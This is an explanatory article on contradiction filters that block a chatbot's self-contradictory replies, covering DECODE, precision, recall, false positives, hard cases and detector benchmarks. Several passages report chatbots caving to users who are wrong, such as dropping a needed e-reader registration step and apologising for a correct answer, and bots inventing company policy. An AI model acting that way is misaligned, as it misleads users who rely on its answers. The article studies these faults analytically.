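# Blocking Inconsistent Chatbot Replies with a Contradiction Filter: Precision, Recall and the Cost of False Positives

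## How a contradiction filter blocks a chatbot's replies

A contradiction filter is a second model that checks a chatbot's replies before the user sees them. It compares each draft reply with the conversation so far and blocks drafts that seem to contradict something the chatbot said earlier. The check is useful because a chatbot writes each reply anew from the text of the conversation, and this process doesn't guarantee that a new reply will agree with earlier ones.

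*I like fish, especially dolphins* (Nie, Williamson and colleagues, 2021) gives an example. A user asks a bot what it does for a living, and the bot answers that it is a stay-at-home mom. The user then asks how many kids it has, and the bot replies, "I don't have any kids yet, but I plan on getting married soon."

Each of the bot's answers sounds normal by itself, but the two contradict each other. A contradiction here means a reply that cannot be true together with something the same speaker said earlier in the conversation.

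The example comes from DECODE, a dataset of contradictory dialogues that Nie and colleagues built. DECODE is also the name of the models they trained on it to detect contradictions. Newer chatbots are far more capable than the ones they studied, but not all stay consistent with what came earlier. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) measured how often seven models kept to a commitment from earlier in a long dialogue. Over 125 scenarios per model, the scores ranged from 62.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 100% for DeepSeek v4 Flash, with GPT-5.4 at 94.4%. Some of the commitments concerned style rather than fact (Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to write as a Victorian correspondent and lapsed into modern speech eight turns later), so the scores are only indirect evidence about contradiction, but they suggest that the problem persists.

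### From draft to gate

The generator is the model that writes the chatbot's replies. Without a filter, its draft goes straight to the user. A contradiction filter adds a separate model, the detector, which takes the draft and the earlier conversation as input and returns a score for how likely the draft is to contradict that conversation.

The best DECODE detector pairs the draft with each of the bot's own earlier lines, scores every pair between 0 and 1, and keeps the highest score, because one contradiction is enough. For example, it would pair the draft about having no kids yet with the bot's opening question about the user's job, which contains nothing to contradict, and with the line about being a stay-at-home mom. If those pairs scored 0.02 and 0.93 (both invented numbers), the draft would get 0.93.

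The system flags a reply when its score is above a set threshold. Nie and colleagues used 0.5 by default, so the system would flag a draft that scores 0.93. The operator can make the filter stricter by lowering the threshold, or laxer by raising it, without retraining the detector.

A contradiction detector acts as a filter when the system checks each draft reply with it before sending. If the detector flags a draft, the system withholds it from the user and has to send something else. Operators can also use a detector without blocking replies, either to count contradictions in old conversations or to pick the best of several drafts by their scores.

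Many chatbots show their answers word by word as they generate them, so a detector that scores only finished replies comes too late unless the system holds the whole reply back. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, deals with this in a filter for harmful answers by rescoring the text after every sentence and cutting the answer off as soon as the score reaches the threshold. A contradiction gate could do the same, though it would sometimes cut a reply off partway through. In the example, the contradiction comes in the first half of a single sentence, so the gate would have to hold back at least that much text.

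### Four outcomes and four rates

A gate either blocks a reply or lets it through, and the reply either is a contradiction or is not. That gives four outcomes:

- a caught contradiction, which the gate rightly blocks;
- a missed contradiction, which reaches the user;
- a false positive, a consistent reply that the detector flags and the gate therefore blocks;
- a correct pass, a consistent reply that reaches the user.

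Take 1,000 draft replies from an imaginary chatbot. Fifty of them are contradictions.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictions | 40 (caught) | 10 (missed) | 50 |
| Consistent replies | 95 (false positives) | 855 (correct passes) | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of real contradictions that the detector flags. If there are 50 contradictions and it flags 40 of them, recall is 40/50, or 80%.

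Precision is the share of flagged replies that are contradictions. The detector flags 135 replies and 40 of them are contradictions, so precision is 40/135, or about 30%.

Precision and recall have the same numerator, the 40 contradictory replies that the detector flagged. Recall divides this number by a row total in the table, which counts every reply the detector should have flagged, while precision divides it by a column total, which counts every reply it did flag. The 95 false positives are included only in the precision calculation, so a filter can have excellent recall even when most of the replies it blocks are fine, and a filter that blocked all 1,000 replies would have perfect recall.

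The false positive rate also counts those 95 replies, but divides them by a different total. Google's teaching material for developers defines it as the share of actual negatives (here, consistent replies) that the detector wrongly flags, which is 95/950, or 10%. It is easy to confuse with the complement of precision, the share of blocked replies that were consistent. That share is seven out of ten in this table, but someone who hears that a filter catches 80% of contradictions and wrongly flags only 10% of consistent replies will probably assume that most blocked replies were contradictions.

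The base rate is the share of contradictions among all drafts before filtering, here 50/1,000, or 5%. It depends on the generator and on the conversations people have with it, whereas the other three measures describe the detector. The residual rate is the share of contradictions among the replies that users see after filtering, here 10/865, or about 1.2%.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is of little help when so few replies are contradictions. The imaginary gate is right 895 times in 1,000, but a gate that never blocked anything would be right 950 times while catching no contradictions. Google advises against relying on accuracy for imbalanced data for this reason. Researchers often report F1 instead, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either is low. The imaginary gate has an F1 of 0.43.

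Someone has to decide which replies are truly contradictions before any of these figures can be calculated. For DECODE's test set of conversations with bots, the person chatting marked the bot's contradictions and three other annotators checked the labels. An operator running the filter has no such labels. The system's logs contain only the totals in the table's bottom row, 135 replies blocked and 865 let through, so people would have to read the replies to work out the rest.

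### In what sense it is a safety gate

The contradiction filter's design comes from filters for harmful content. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020), Xu, Ju and colleagues at Facebook AI Research added a "safety layer" to a chatbot. A classifier checked the bot's reply for offensive language, and if it flagged the reply, the system sent a harmless message instead. Several of the DECODE authors also worked at Facebook AI Research, and Jason Weston co-wrote both papers. BlenderBot 3, a later chatbot from the same company, ran in public with this kind of classifier as a "second line of defense", according to *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023).

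The pattern is still in use. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), the model Jev scores a chatbot's answer for harmfulness, and the system blocks the answer at 0.50 or more, the same cut-off as DECODE's default. *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* documents a commercial version from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. It scores how well a reply agrees with a reference document the operator supplies and blocks replies that score too low. It does not compare the bot's replies with one another.

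A contradiction detector, though, also needs to see the earlier turns. The evidence that a reply is harmful is usually in the reply itself, as Na points out, and Jev scored answers without seeing the user's question. No detector could catch the stay-at-home mom contradiction from the reply alone. *VISTA* (2025), which breaks a reply into separate claims and checks each one, shows how much the earlier turns matter even to strong models. On a test with 250 contradictory and 250 consistent dialogues, giving the checking model the full conversation raised F1 by 9.3 points for GPT-4o and by 61.2 points for GPT-5, mostly because the models found contradictions they had missed without it.

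The larger difference is that a filter for harmful content is meant to prevent harm, while most contradictions are faults of quality. Nie and colleagues describe them as "jarring". They break the flow of the conversation and make the user lose trust in the bot. The person who asked about the kids had a worse conversation but was not harmed.

Some contradictions can do harm, most clearly in medical advice. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) spread the options of clinical multiple-choice questions over several turns. A model first chose between the right answer and a wrong one, then could keep or change its choice as each later turn offered another wrong answer. On a set of published clinical cases, GPT-5.2's final accuracy was only 2.3 percentage points lower than when it saw all the options at once. When every option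 was wrong and the model should have kept endorsing none of them, its success rate fell by 29.5 points. A chatbot that behaved like this with a patient would first decline to endorse a diagnosis and then adopt a false one, and a filter might help by blocking the second reply. But a chatbot that replaces a wrong diagnosis with the right one also contradicts its earlier reply, and blocking that correction would be bad for the patient.

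Consistent replies can also be wrong. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, had 1,298 people in the UK work through medical scenarios, most of them with help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which are now older models. In one conversation the model recommended calling a partial US phone number and also Triple Zero, the Australian emergency line. A contradiction gate might have caught the mismatch, but it would not have blocked a bot that recommended the Australian number every time, which is no use to someone in Britain. In another case, two users described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One got advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other got the correct advice to seek emergency care. A gate that compares replies only within a single conversation cannot detect that inconsistency.

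Contradictions are also a risk in customer service and legal advice. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts, regulators and insurers are making businesses pay when their chatbots invent answers that sound like company policy. If a bank's bot quotes a monthly fee of $10 and later tells the same customer that the account is free, at least one answer is wrong and the customer may act on it. The same is true if a bot gives a tenant two different deadlines for an appeal. However, a contradiction filter won't block an invented policy if the bot states it consistently.

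The contradiction filter is built like a safety gate, but it serves a safety purpose only where a user might act on the contradictory reply and be harmed. The bots in the 2021 study were made for conversation.

### The 2021 proposal

Nie and colleagues tested their detectors on recorded conversations between people and bots, rather than as a live filter, and compared the flags with human labels. The best detector caught about three quarters of the contradictions, but about three of every four replies it flagged did not contain contradictions. They called this precision "not satisfactory". However, they found recall acceptable, along with a measure of performance that does not depend on the threshold, and wrote that this "indicates its potential usage for strict blocking of inconsistent utterances". The passage appears in the main text of the 2020 preprint, *I like fish, especially dolphins*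 (Nie, Williamson and colleagues), and in an appendix to the published paper.

Nie and colleagues said openly that their detector, whose flags were wrong about three times in four, was not good enough, yet in the same paragraph they proposed using it to block replies. This is a strange proposal to draw from that result. When a detector marks old conversations for a person to review, that many false alarms are a nuisance, but the reviewer discards them. A filter has no reviewer, so each false positive is a sound reply that the user never gets. Xu and colleagues had already warned, about their own safety layer, that if the classifier "red flags too many safe utterances, the conversational experience will suffer".

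## What counts as an inconsistent reply

The number of false positives depends on what counts as consistent. A reply contradicts an earlier statement if the same speaker made both, both belong to the same conversation, and they cannot both be true. It is not enough for the reply to be unlikely given the earlier statement. Relaxing any of these conditions defines a different fault, which often needs a different check.

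Nie and colleagues formally define the task as deciding whether the last line of a dialogue contradicts anything said earlier by any speaker. But in practice, DECODE is about self-contradiction. The people who chatted with the bots marked only lines in which a bot contradicted itself, and the best detector compares a line only with earlier lines by the same speaker.

### Five kinds of inconsistency

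ABC-Eval, a scheme for labelling individual faults in chatbot replies, separates self-contradiction from similar faults. Finch, Finch and Choi (2022) introduced it in *Don't Forget Your ABC's* and tested it on four chatbots. In one of their pilot conversations, a bot unambiguously contradicted itself by saying that it hadn't been to church in a long time and then, in its next reply, that it didn't think it had ever been to a church service.

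ABC-Eval has a separate label for replies that contradict or misremember what the *user* said, as when a user mentions having no pets and the bot later asks about their dog. Finch, Paek and Choi (2023) point out in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis* that existing contradiction detectors did not address this fault. Of the 1,634 replies in their study, human annotators marked about 150 as contradicting the user and about 100 as contradicting the bot itself.

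A bot can also contradict its persona, the description of a character that the operator gives it before the conversation starts. If the persona is a nurse and the bot says it teaches maths, it has broken its instructions, but it has not contradicted itself unless it has already said it is a nurse. An operator could count this as a self-contradiction by treating the persona as something the bot has already said. *VISTA* allows for this because it keeps a running store of the bot's claims, which the operator can fill in advance with, for example, the identity and role of a virtual museum guide.

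A reply can agree with everything the bot has said and still contradict a source document. One of *VISTA*'s examples is a reply that calls Big Science Park an indoor laboratory when the reference text describes it as outdoor.

Finally, a bot can give different answers in separate conversations. In *PICON*, Kim, Im and colleagues (2026) interviewed chatbots that play a particular person, the kind researchers use in place of human participants. They then asked the same basic questions, such as year of birth, in a new conversation. Across eight groups of these chatbots, the average share of matching answers ranged from 31% to 92%.

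A filter that reads only the bot's own earlier turns can detect the first of these faults directly and some of the others by luck:

| The reply conflicts with | Can the filter detect it? |
|---|---|
| the bot's own earlier statement | Yes, in principle |
| something the user said | Only if the bot had repeated it |
| the assigned persona | Only if the bot had already stated that part of the persona |
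| a source document | Only if the bot had earlier reported the document correctly |
| an answer in another conversation | No |

The "yes" in the top row doesn't cover every case. For example, a user asks whether the bot has children, the bot answers "Yes, two", and later it says it has never been a parent. Anyone who saw the question would notice the contradiction, but "Yes, two" is meaningless without the question. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that their pairwise detector cannot handle reasoning that depends on what both speakers said.

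Some contradictions also involve more than two lines. In an interview from PICON, a chatbot named its spouse, then said that the person of that name had died in 2004, and then gave 2018 as the date on its marriage certificate. Any two of these statements can be true together, but all three cannot. The definition should therefore cover a reply that conflicts with several earlier statements taken together, although detectors that score one pair of lines at a time, such as the best one in DECODE, will miss it.

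### Hard cases

Whether two claims contradict each other can depend on context. *VISTA* gives an example in which the assistant says that its brother lives out of town and also that its brother lives in the city. The claims are compatible if there are two brothers, but in the original conversation they clearly contradicted each other. So "cannot be true together" has to apply to what the speaker meant in context. Somebody labelling the pair without the conversation could reasonably call it consistent.

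Changes over time cause a similar problem. "I haven't had lunch" and "I had soup for lunch" are both true if lunch came in between. A change over time can't explain the church example, because the later statement covers the bot's whole life. Other cases are less clear. Kim and colleagues count it as a direct contradiction when a chatbot calls itself a retired school librarian and later says it works at an elementary school. Most listeners would be puzzled, but retired people do go back to work, so both statements can be true.

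Kim and colleagues also gave 63 people the same 50-question interview, and the model that judged the answers flagged about 6% of them as contradictory. Some of these may have been slips by the interviewees and others errors by the model. A filter that used these judgements would have blocked all of these answers, even though they came from people talking about their own lives.

The speaker must also have *asserted* both statements, which rules out jokes, hypotheticals and performances. If a user asks a chatbot for the best case for a carbon tax and then for the best case against it, the two replies will disagree on almost everything, but the bot has done what the user wanted. Similarly, a chatbot that writes a first-person short story whose narrator has three children isn't asserting that it has three children itself. Detecting that the bot wasn't speaking for itself requires the user's requests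 as well as the sentences being compared.

Whether conflicting opinions count as inconsistent is a policy choice. *VISTA* tracks opinions because a later turn may contradict a view the bot expressed earlier. Kim and colleagues leave out preferences, values and personality because real people hold attitudes that seem to conflict, such as being extroverted and preferring to stay at home. DECODE includes them. In one of its examples, a speaker sympathises with someone who got cigarette ash on their work trousers ("that sucks really bad") and later says that such stains are no big deal. The dataset labels this a contradiction, although the two lines don't conflict on any fact about the world.

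An inconsistency is harder to spot when only a qualifier changes. In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) planted one subtle flaw in an otherwise good conversation to test models that judge conversations. For self-contradiction, they told the generating model to avoid obvious reversals and change a qualifier instead, so that "primary factor" becomes "one of several factors". On the strict definition this is not a contradiction, since a primary factor is usually one of several. But a reader who had planned around the primary factor would now have a different picture, without any warning of the change. A definition loose enough to catch this would also catch a great deal of ordinary rephrasing.

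The last hard case is a bot that gives way when the user pushes back. *MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) tested for this under the name "self-coherence". In its example, a bot explains how to set up an e-reader, including registering the device after connecting it to wifi. Later the user says the e-reader is on wifi and asks the bot to confirm that all that's left is to choose a book. Most of the leading models of the time agreed, leaving out the registration step they had given earlier. The researchers kept only test conversations that at least three of six models failed, so the example illustrates the fault but can't be used to estimate how often it occurs.

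This is a real contradiction, and it is harmful because the user may end up with a device that doesn't work. A filter that reads only the bot's turns is badly suited to catching it. If the bot replies "Yes, exactly, enjoy your book!", the false claim appears only in the user's question. The user who pushes back is also sometimes right, and a reversal that corrects the bot's error can use the same words as a mistaken one.

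### When the bot corrects itself

Suppose a bank's chatbot tells a customer that an account is free. A few turns later it drafts a correction: "I told you earlier that this account is free. That was wrong. It costs $10 a month." The draft is a contradiction by definition, so a gate with a flawless detector would block it, and the customer would still believe the account is free.

The problem gets worse as the conversation continues. The wrong statement about the fee stays among the bot's earlier turns, so the gate compares every later draft with it and blocks every attempt to correct it. A draft about the fee can pass only if it repeats the mistake or avoids stating the fee. Making the detector more accurate doesn't help, because a weaker detector would let some of the corrections through.

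Precision and recall also don't reveal this harm. An evaluator who follows the definition will count the blocked correction as a caught contradiction, which raises both measures. A filter could have no false positives and still keep customers from learning that they had been misinformed.

Blocking corrections matters more for a bot that answers questions about fees, deadlines or symptoms than for one that makes small talk about an invented life, which has few facts to correct. A question-answering bot may need to correct itself after looking something up mid-conversation or after the user points out an error. DECODE's published figures do not separate corrections from other contradictions, so we can't tell from them how often a detector would block a correction.

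In one DECODE example, a speaker hopes that a friend and some old companions will stay in touch. The friend answers that people sometimes grow apart. "Yeah, that's true," the speaker replies, and advises the friend to forget about them. DECODE labels this last line a contradiction, but it reads at least as naturally as someone being persuaded. Labels like this give a detector no basis for distinguishing a change of mind from a lapse.

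An obvious remedy is to have the gate block only *unacknowledged* contradictions. Tang and colleagues make the same distinction. Their flawed conversations shift position silently, while their good ones must stay consistent or, if the assistant's understanding has changed, say what changed and why. This fits the concern about losing the user's trust. A customer who is told that an account is free and then that it costs $10 doesn't know which statement to believe unless the chatbot also says that the first was wrong, though the correction may still annoy them.

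The remedy has a serious weakness, though, because a chatbot can openly acknowledge changing its position without the new position being any better. A chatbot that gives way to a user who is wrong can easily say, "You're right, I apologise for the mistake." A gate that exempts acknowledged changes would let this through along with the honest corrections. In the e-reader case, the bot could apologise for having mentioned registration, which would make its wrong answer much more convincing.

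If the bot gave the wrong fee earlier and now writes "The account costs $10 a month" without acknowledging the change, the draft is true but contradicts the earlier answer. Blocking it would keep the right fee from the customer. The draft needs a sentence acknowledging the correction, which a filter that can only pass or block drafts cannot add.

To tell a good reversal from a bad one, the system needs some evidence about which statement is true. *VISTA* suggests one way to use such evidence. In its standard form, it checks each claim against a reference document and stores the claim only if the document or an earlier stored claim supports it, or if it is a matter of opinion or experience. If the check works, the false statement that the account is free would not be stored, so the later correction would not contradict anything in the store. But this requires a trustworthy document, such as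 the bank's list of fees. An operator who has one can check each draft against it directly.

For a bot that gives factual answers, it is better to block only unacknowledged contradictions, as long as something else checks whether the new statement is right. The plain definition, which also counts acknowledged changes, does less harm when the bot has an invented life, because there is usually no truth for a correction to restore. Exempting acknowledged changes also requires new labels, because DECODE's labels only distinguish contradiction from non-contradiction.

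### How far people agree

With this many hard cases, people disagree about which replies are inconsistent. To build DECODE, Nie and colleagues paid people to write dialogues that ended in a deliberate contradiction, then asked three others to check a sample of about 6,300. All three confirmed the contradiction in 65% of cases, and two of the three did in another 19%. In the remaining 16%, at least two of the three did not see the contradiction the writer intended.

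For their main test set, Nie and colleagues kept only the examples on which all the checkers agreed. This gives clean labels but removes the cases on which people differ. They then inferred from the checkers' agreement that people spot such contradictions quickly and that detectors lag far behind. This inference is partly circular, because they had already excluded the examples on which the checkers disagreed.

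The share of replies counted as contradictions can double depending on how many judges must agree. In a separate experiment, Nie and colleagues had three people judge replies by the chatbot BlenderBot at points in conversations where people had already marked a contradiction. The share of its ordinary replies that counted as contradictions was 84.2% when two of the three judges had to agree and 42.1% when all three did.

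Deliberate contradictions ought to be easier to recognise than the ones bots produce by accident, and the ABC-Eval data suggest that they are. Finch and colleagues trained the annotators on three practice conversations with feedback and admitted only those who made mistakes on fewer than three turns of the last one. The 2023 study compared two annotators' labels on the same 1,634 replies. The labels matched on 93.1% of replies, but despite this training, the F1 for self-contradiction was only 44.3 out of 100.

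F1 usually compares a detector with the truth. Here one annotator's labels stand in for the truth and the other's for the detector's output. If *B* is the number of replies that both marked as contradictions, and *D* the number that only one of them marked, then

F1 = 2*B* / (2*B* + *D*).

The F1 formula excludes replies that neither annotator marked, so F1 can be low even when overall agreement is high. The published figures imply that both annotators marked about 45 replies as self-contradictions and that only one of them marked another 113 or so. When one annotator called a reply a self-contradiction, the other agreed a little less than half the time. The F1 for contradictions of the user was similar, at 48.8.

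Agreement seems higher in PICON, where five annotators labelled 200 answers and averaged 0.885 on Gwet's AC1, a measure that corrects for chance and on which 1 is perfect. But the ABC-Eval annotators would score about 0.92 on the same measure. AC1 gives credit for agreeing that a reply is fine, and most replies are, so annotators can score highly and still disagree widely about which replies are contradictions, which is the judgement a gate depends on.

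A precision well below 100% doesn't by itself prove that a detector is bad, because people also disagree about which replies are inconsistent. If one trained ABC-Eval annotator had read the whole conversation and acted as the filter, and we had checked the flags against the other annotator's labels, the precision would have been around 44%. A detector could score higher than that, because a majority vote among several people gives steadier labels than one person does, and a detector might match the majority better than any individual.

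The choice of labels can also change precision while the detector stays the same. The imaginary gate blocks 135 replies, of which 40 are contradictions. Suppose 20 of the other 95 are disputed, meaning that one or two readers in three would call them contradictions. If only unanimous cases count, precision stays at 40/135, or 30%. If disputed cases also count, it rises to 60/135, or 44%.

Something like this probably happened in DECODE's own test on recorded conversations. The detector flagged 74.3% of the bot lines that all three checkers called contradictions, which is also the recall that Nie and colleagues report for the whole test, so it seems that only unanimous cases counted as contradictions. The detector also flagged 44% of the lines that one checker called a contradiction and 46% of those that two did, and under that rule each of these flags was a false positive. Nie and colleagues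 don't say how many such lines there were, so it isn't possible to calculate how much the precision would rise if those lines counted as contradictions.

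## How contradiction detectors work and how well they score on balanced tests

Contradiction detectors grew out of natural language inference, an older task in which a model reads two short texts and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or is neutral toward it. "I am a stay-at-home mom" entails "I have at least one child," meaning that the second sentence follows from the first. It contradicts "I have never had children" and is neutral toward "I like gardening," which could be true or false of a stay-at-home mom.

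Researchers have published large collections of sentence pairs with these three labels, so developers can train a detector on existing data. Most of the pairs don't come from conversations. One exception is Dialogue NLI, a 2019 dataset whose pairs come from persona descriptions and lines of dialogue, according to *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026).

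Nie and colleagues kept the method but merged entailment and neutral into a single label, non-contradiction, because detecting contradictions doesn't require determining whether a reply follows from an earlier line. Most pairs of lines in an ordinary conversation are neutral. For example, what a bot says about its job usually has no bearing on what it says about the weather. A detector therefore avoids false positives mainly by giving low contradiction scores to lines that have little to do with each other.

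The detector is built on RoBERTa, a language model that had already learned general patterns of English from a large body of text. It was trained further on 27,184 DECODE dialogues, half of which end in a contradiction. This training pushes the detector's score towards 1 on the contradictory examples and towards 0 on the others.

### Two designs

Nie and colleagues tried two ways of applying such a model to a conversation. Here, *u*ₙ is the new reply, *u*₀ to *u*ₙ₋₁ are the earlier lines, and *f* is the trained model.

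The whole-history design, which they call "unstructured", joins all the earlier lines into one long text, with a marker before each line to show who is speaking. The model compares this text with the new reply in one step:

score = *f*([*u*₀, *u*₁, …, *u*ₙ₋₁], *u*ₙ)

The pairwise design, which they call "utterance-based", is the one their best detector uses. If *S* is the set of earlier lines by the same speaker, the score is the highest result from any pair:

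score = max { *f*(*u*ᵢ, *u*ₙ) : *u*ᵢ in *S* }

The pairwise design can also show a reviewer which earlier lines a blocked reply seemed to contradict, by listing every line whose pair scored above a second cut-off. But because the design uses the maximum pair score, one wrongly scored pair is enough to flag a good reply, and longer conversations have more pairs that could be scored wrongly.

On paper the whole-history design should be better, because the model sees the user's questions and can combine several lines.

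### The 2021 results

A balanced test has as many contradictions as consistent replies. A detector that never flags anything gets only 50% on such a test, so accuracy is easier to interpret here than in live use, where contradictions are rare. Nie and colleagues used two balanced tests and two diagnostic ones, each containing only one kind of dialogue. These were the results for RoBERTa trained on DECODE:

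| Test | Correct answer | Whole-history accuracy | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written dialogues | Half contradictory | 96.85% | 93.19% |
| Conversations with bots | Half contradictory | 70.03% | 84.69% |
| Two unrelated lines added | All contradictory | 97.5% | 91.5% |
| Contradicted turns removed | All consistent | 34.4% | 78.4% |

The whole-history detector was almost four points better on human-written dialogues and almost 15 points worse on conversations with bots. The bot conversations are much closer to what a gate would check, although some participants had instructions to goad the bots into contradicting themselves.

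The user's lines might have confused the whole-history detector, so Nie and colleagues also gave it only the last speaker's lines, the same ones the pairwise detector uses. Its accuracy on the bot conversations rose only from 70.03% to 73.17%, so most of the pairwise detector's advantage seems to come from making the comparisons separately.

The test with the contradicted turns removed shows what went wrong. Nie and colleagues took contradictory dialogues from the human-written test and deleted the turns that the last line contradicts. In one dialogue, a speaker reacts to a meal of Brussels sprouts and liver with "Oh, disgusting" and later says it sounds delicious. Without the "disgusting" exchange, the last line doesn't contradict anything the speaker has said.

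All 2,011 dialogues in this test are consistent, so every flag is a false positive and the false positive rate is 100% minus the accuracy. That rate was 65.6% for the whole-history detector and 21.6% for the pairwise one. The whole-history detector flagged this many replies even though the statements they had contradicted were no longer in the text, so its output must have depended largely on the last line.

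Nie and colleagues attribute this to "superficial patterns" in the training data. Such patterns are likely because paid writers composed the contradictory endings, while the consistent dialogues came unchanged from existing collections of conversations. A model can do well on this data by learning to recognise the paid writers' style. It may, for example, learn that a last line that sounds like a rebuttal is usually a contradiction. The same shortcut works on the human-written test, whose dialogues come from the same two sources, but fails on lines written by bots.

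The shortcut would also help on the test in which Nie and colleagues inserted a random two-line exchange between the conflicting lines to see whether the detector could still connect them. The whole-history detector caught 97.5% of these contradictions, but a detector that ignored the history could have done the same by recognising the last lines. The two diagnostic tests are informative only together. Averaging them gives about 66% for the whole-history detector and 85% for the pairwise one, close to how each did on the bot conversations.

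The pairwise detector also had a high false positive rate, at one in five, although these cases were unusually hard because someone wrote each last line to sound contradictory.

Its 84.69% accuracy on the bot conversations also combines two very different error rates. Its recall was 74.3%, apparently on the same contradictions as in this test. If so, it missed about a quarter of the contradictions but wrongly flagged only about 5% of the consistent replies. Its precision would then be roughly 94% on the balanced test, compared with 24% on the full conversations, where contradictions are rare.

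Scores on the human-written test also poorly predicted which model would do best on bot conversations. Nie and colleagues tried the pairwise design with two other language models, Electra and BART. Both scored within about 1.5 points of RoBERTa on human-written dialogues, with BART slightly ahead, but four to six points below RoBERTa on bot conversations. The source of the training data mattered more than the choice of model. On bot conversations, a pairwise RoBERTa reached 73.17% when trained on general inference pairs and 75.26% when trained on Dialogue NLI. Training on all of these datasets plus DECODE gave 83.64%, slightly less than training on DECODE alone.

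The human-written test also had a stricter score, for which the detector had to identify exactly the lines that people had marked as evidence. The pairwise detector's result fell from 93.19% to 80.86%, so in about one dialogue in eight its verdict was right but its evidence was incomplete or wrong.

### Restoring what a line leaves out

A pairwise detector could handle "Yes, two", the answer to the question about children, if the line could be understood without the question. In *Improving Bot Response Contradiction Detection via Utterance Rewriting*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained a model to make each of the bot's lines understandable on its own by replacing pronouns with what they refer to and filling in missing words. "Yes, two" might become "Yes, I have two children", which a detector can compare with a later claim that the bot has never been a parent.

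Rewriting raised the area under the precision-recall curve by 6.5 percentage points. This measure summarises precision across all levels of recall, so the gain doesn't depend on one threshold. The share of cases in which the detector got both the verdict and the evidence right rose by 4.5 points.

These gains are useful, but rewriting can also introduce mistakes. If the bot says "she moved to Leeds" about its mother and the rewriter changes "she" to "my sister", the detector will compare the next reply with a statement the bot never made, which gives the filter a new source of false positives.

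### Training on contradictions that bots produce

DECODE's other weakness is that people deliberately wrote the contradictions in its training examples. In *A Large Collection of Model-generated Contradictory Responses for Consistency-aware Dialogue Systems*, Sato, Akama and colleagues (2024) instead collected contradictions from eight chatbots, including three generations of BlenderBot and an early ChatGPT.

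The researchers looked for points in existing conversations where one speaker asks a follow-up question about something the other has said, because bots often contradict themselves when they answer such questions. Each bot then wrote an answer, and three people judged whether it contradicted the earlier statement. An answer counted as contradictory if at least two judges found a contradiction, and as consistent only if none did. The researchers left out answers with one vote for contradiction, which removed many disputed cases. This left 10,503 contradictory and 17,271 consistent replies.

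Bots turned out to contradict themselves differently from people who do it on purpose. Sato and colleagues describe three differences or recurring patterns:

- Some replies conflict with themselves. Asked about a planned trip to a new place, one bot answered that it had been there before and that the place was in a country it had never visited. For seven of the eight bots, between 8% and 24% of a sample of contradictory replies had this fault. None of 200 human-written contradictions did.
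- Some replies take over the other speaker's facts. A bot that had talked about photographing snow at the weekend later said it had enjoyed the cold rain, which was the weather the *other* speaker had described.
- Many are ambiguous. Once one judge had called a reply contradictory, the other two agreed in 78.4% of cases for human-written replies but in only 30.4% for bots' replies.

To find out whether this matters for detection, Sato and colleagues trained two pairwise RoBERTa detectors, one on DECODE and the other on bots' replies. Each training set had 8,023 contradictory and 8,023 consistent replies. They tested both detectors on one bot at a time and left that bot's replies out of the second detector's training data.

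| Balanced test | Trained on DECODE | Trained on bots' replies |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written dialogues | 95.2% | 84.2% |
| New bot replies (range over eight bots) | 54.0–65.5% | 69.0–80.0% |
| DECODE's conversations with bots | 74.9% | 78.7% |

The test in the middle row was biased against DECODE detectors, which explains why one scored barely above chance on some bots. To find contradictions efficiently, Sato and colleagues had each bot generate 100 candidate answers and kept the one that an existing DECODE detector scored as most contradictory. Every consistent reply in the test had therefore been scored as more contradictory than 99 alternatives, so the test is full of the kind of reply that a DECODE detector wrongly flags.

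The last row is a fairer test, because nobody selected those conversations by detector score. There, the new training data gave a 3.8-point advantage. When Sato and colleagues trained a detector on all of DECODE, about twice as much data, it scored 82.9%, higher than the one trained on bots' replies. They suggest this is because DECODE's training dialogues and its bot conversations are both mostly between speakers meeting for the first time.

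So training on real contradictions helps, but probably by less than the 15 or 20 points shown for some bots in the middle row. It may also help most with disputed cases. Among the contradictions that only the newly trained detector caught, 51.3% had just two judges' votes, compared with 43.3% of those that both detectors caught. An operator who treats only unanimous cases as contradictions would count some of these extra catches as false positives.

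The dataset is also dated, as only 113 of its 10,503 contradictions came from ChatGPT. Sato and colleagues examined 50 of those for internal conflict and found none. A detector trained on this data learns mostly from mistakes that newer bots may no longer make.

### Language models as judges

A general language model can also detect contradictions without special training. The operator gives it the conversation and the new reply, and asks whether the reply contradicts anything the bot has said. Like the whole-history detector, this LLM judge is given the user's questions, but it wasn't trained on the work of DECODE's paid writers, so it shouldn't have picked up their style.

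*Red Teaming Language Models for Processing Contradictory Dialogues* (2024) asks the model whether a dialogue contains a contradiction anywhere. That is suitable for reviewing old conversations, but a filter must check whether the newest reply introduces a contradiction. Otherwise, one old contradiction would make it block every later reply.

*VISTA* has the model judge a reply claim by claim. When the model extracts the claims, it replaces pronouns with names and spells out anything the reply takes for granted. For example, "I didn't know that embroidery is a needlework technique" yields two claims: that embroidery is a needlework technique, and that the speaker didn't know this. If the model can't verify a claim from the reference document or the store of earlier claims, it labels the claim as contradicted, lacking evidence, a matter of opinion or experience, or equivalent to "I don't know".

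The 500 dialogues in its contradiction test, half of them contradictory, came from Sato and colleagues' collection. Each model judged them in a single prompt and also claim by claim, with the full conversation available at every step. The published precision and recall determine how many replies each method flagged:

| Model and method | Caught, of 250 | Wrongly flagged, of 250 | Precision | F1 |
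|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, single prompt | 217 | 20 | 91.6% | 89.1 |
| GPT-5, claim by claim | 216 | 36 | 85.7% | 86.1 |
| GPT-4o, single prompt | 159 | 18 | 89.8% | 74.5 |
| GPT-4o, claim by claim | 207 | 48 | 81.2% | 82.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3, single prompt | 130 | 20 | 86.7% | 65.0 |
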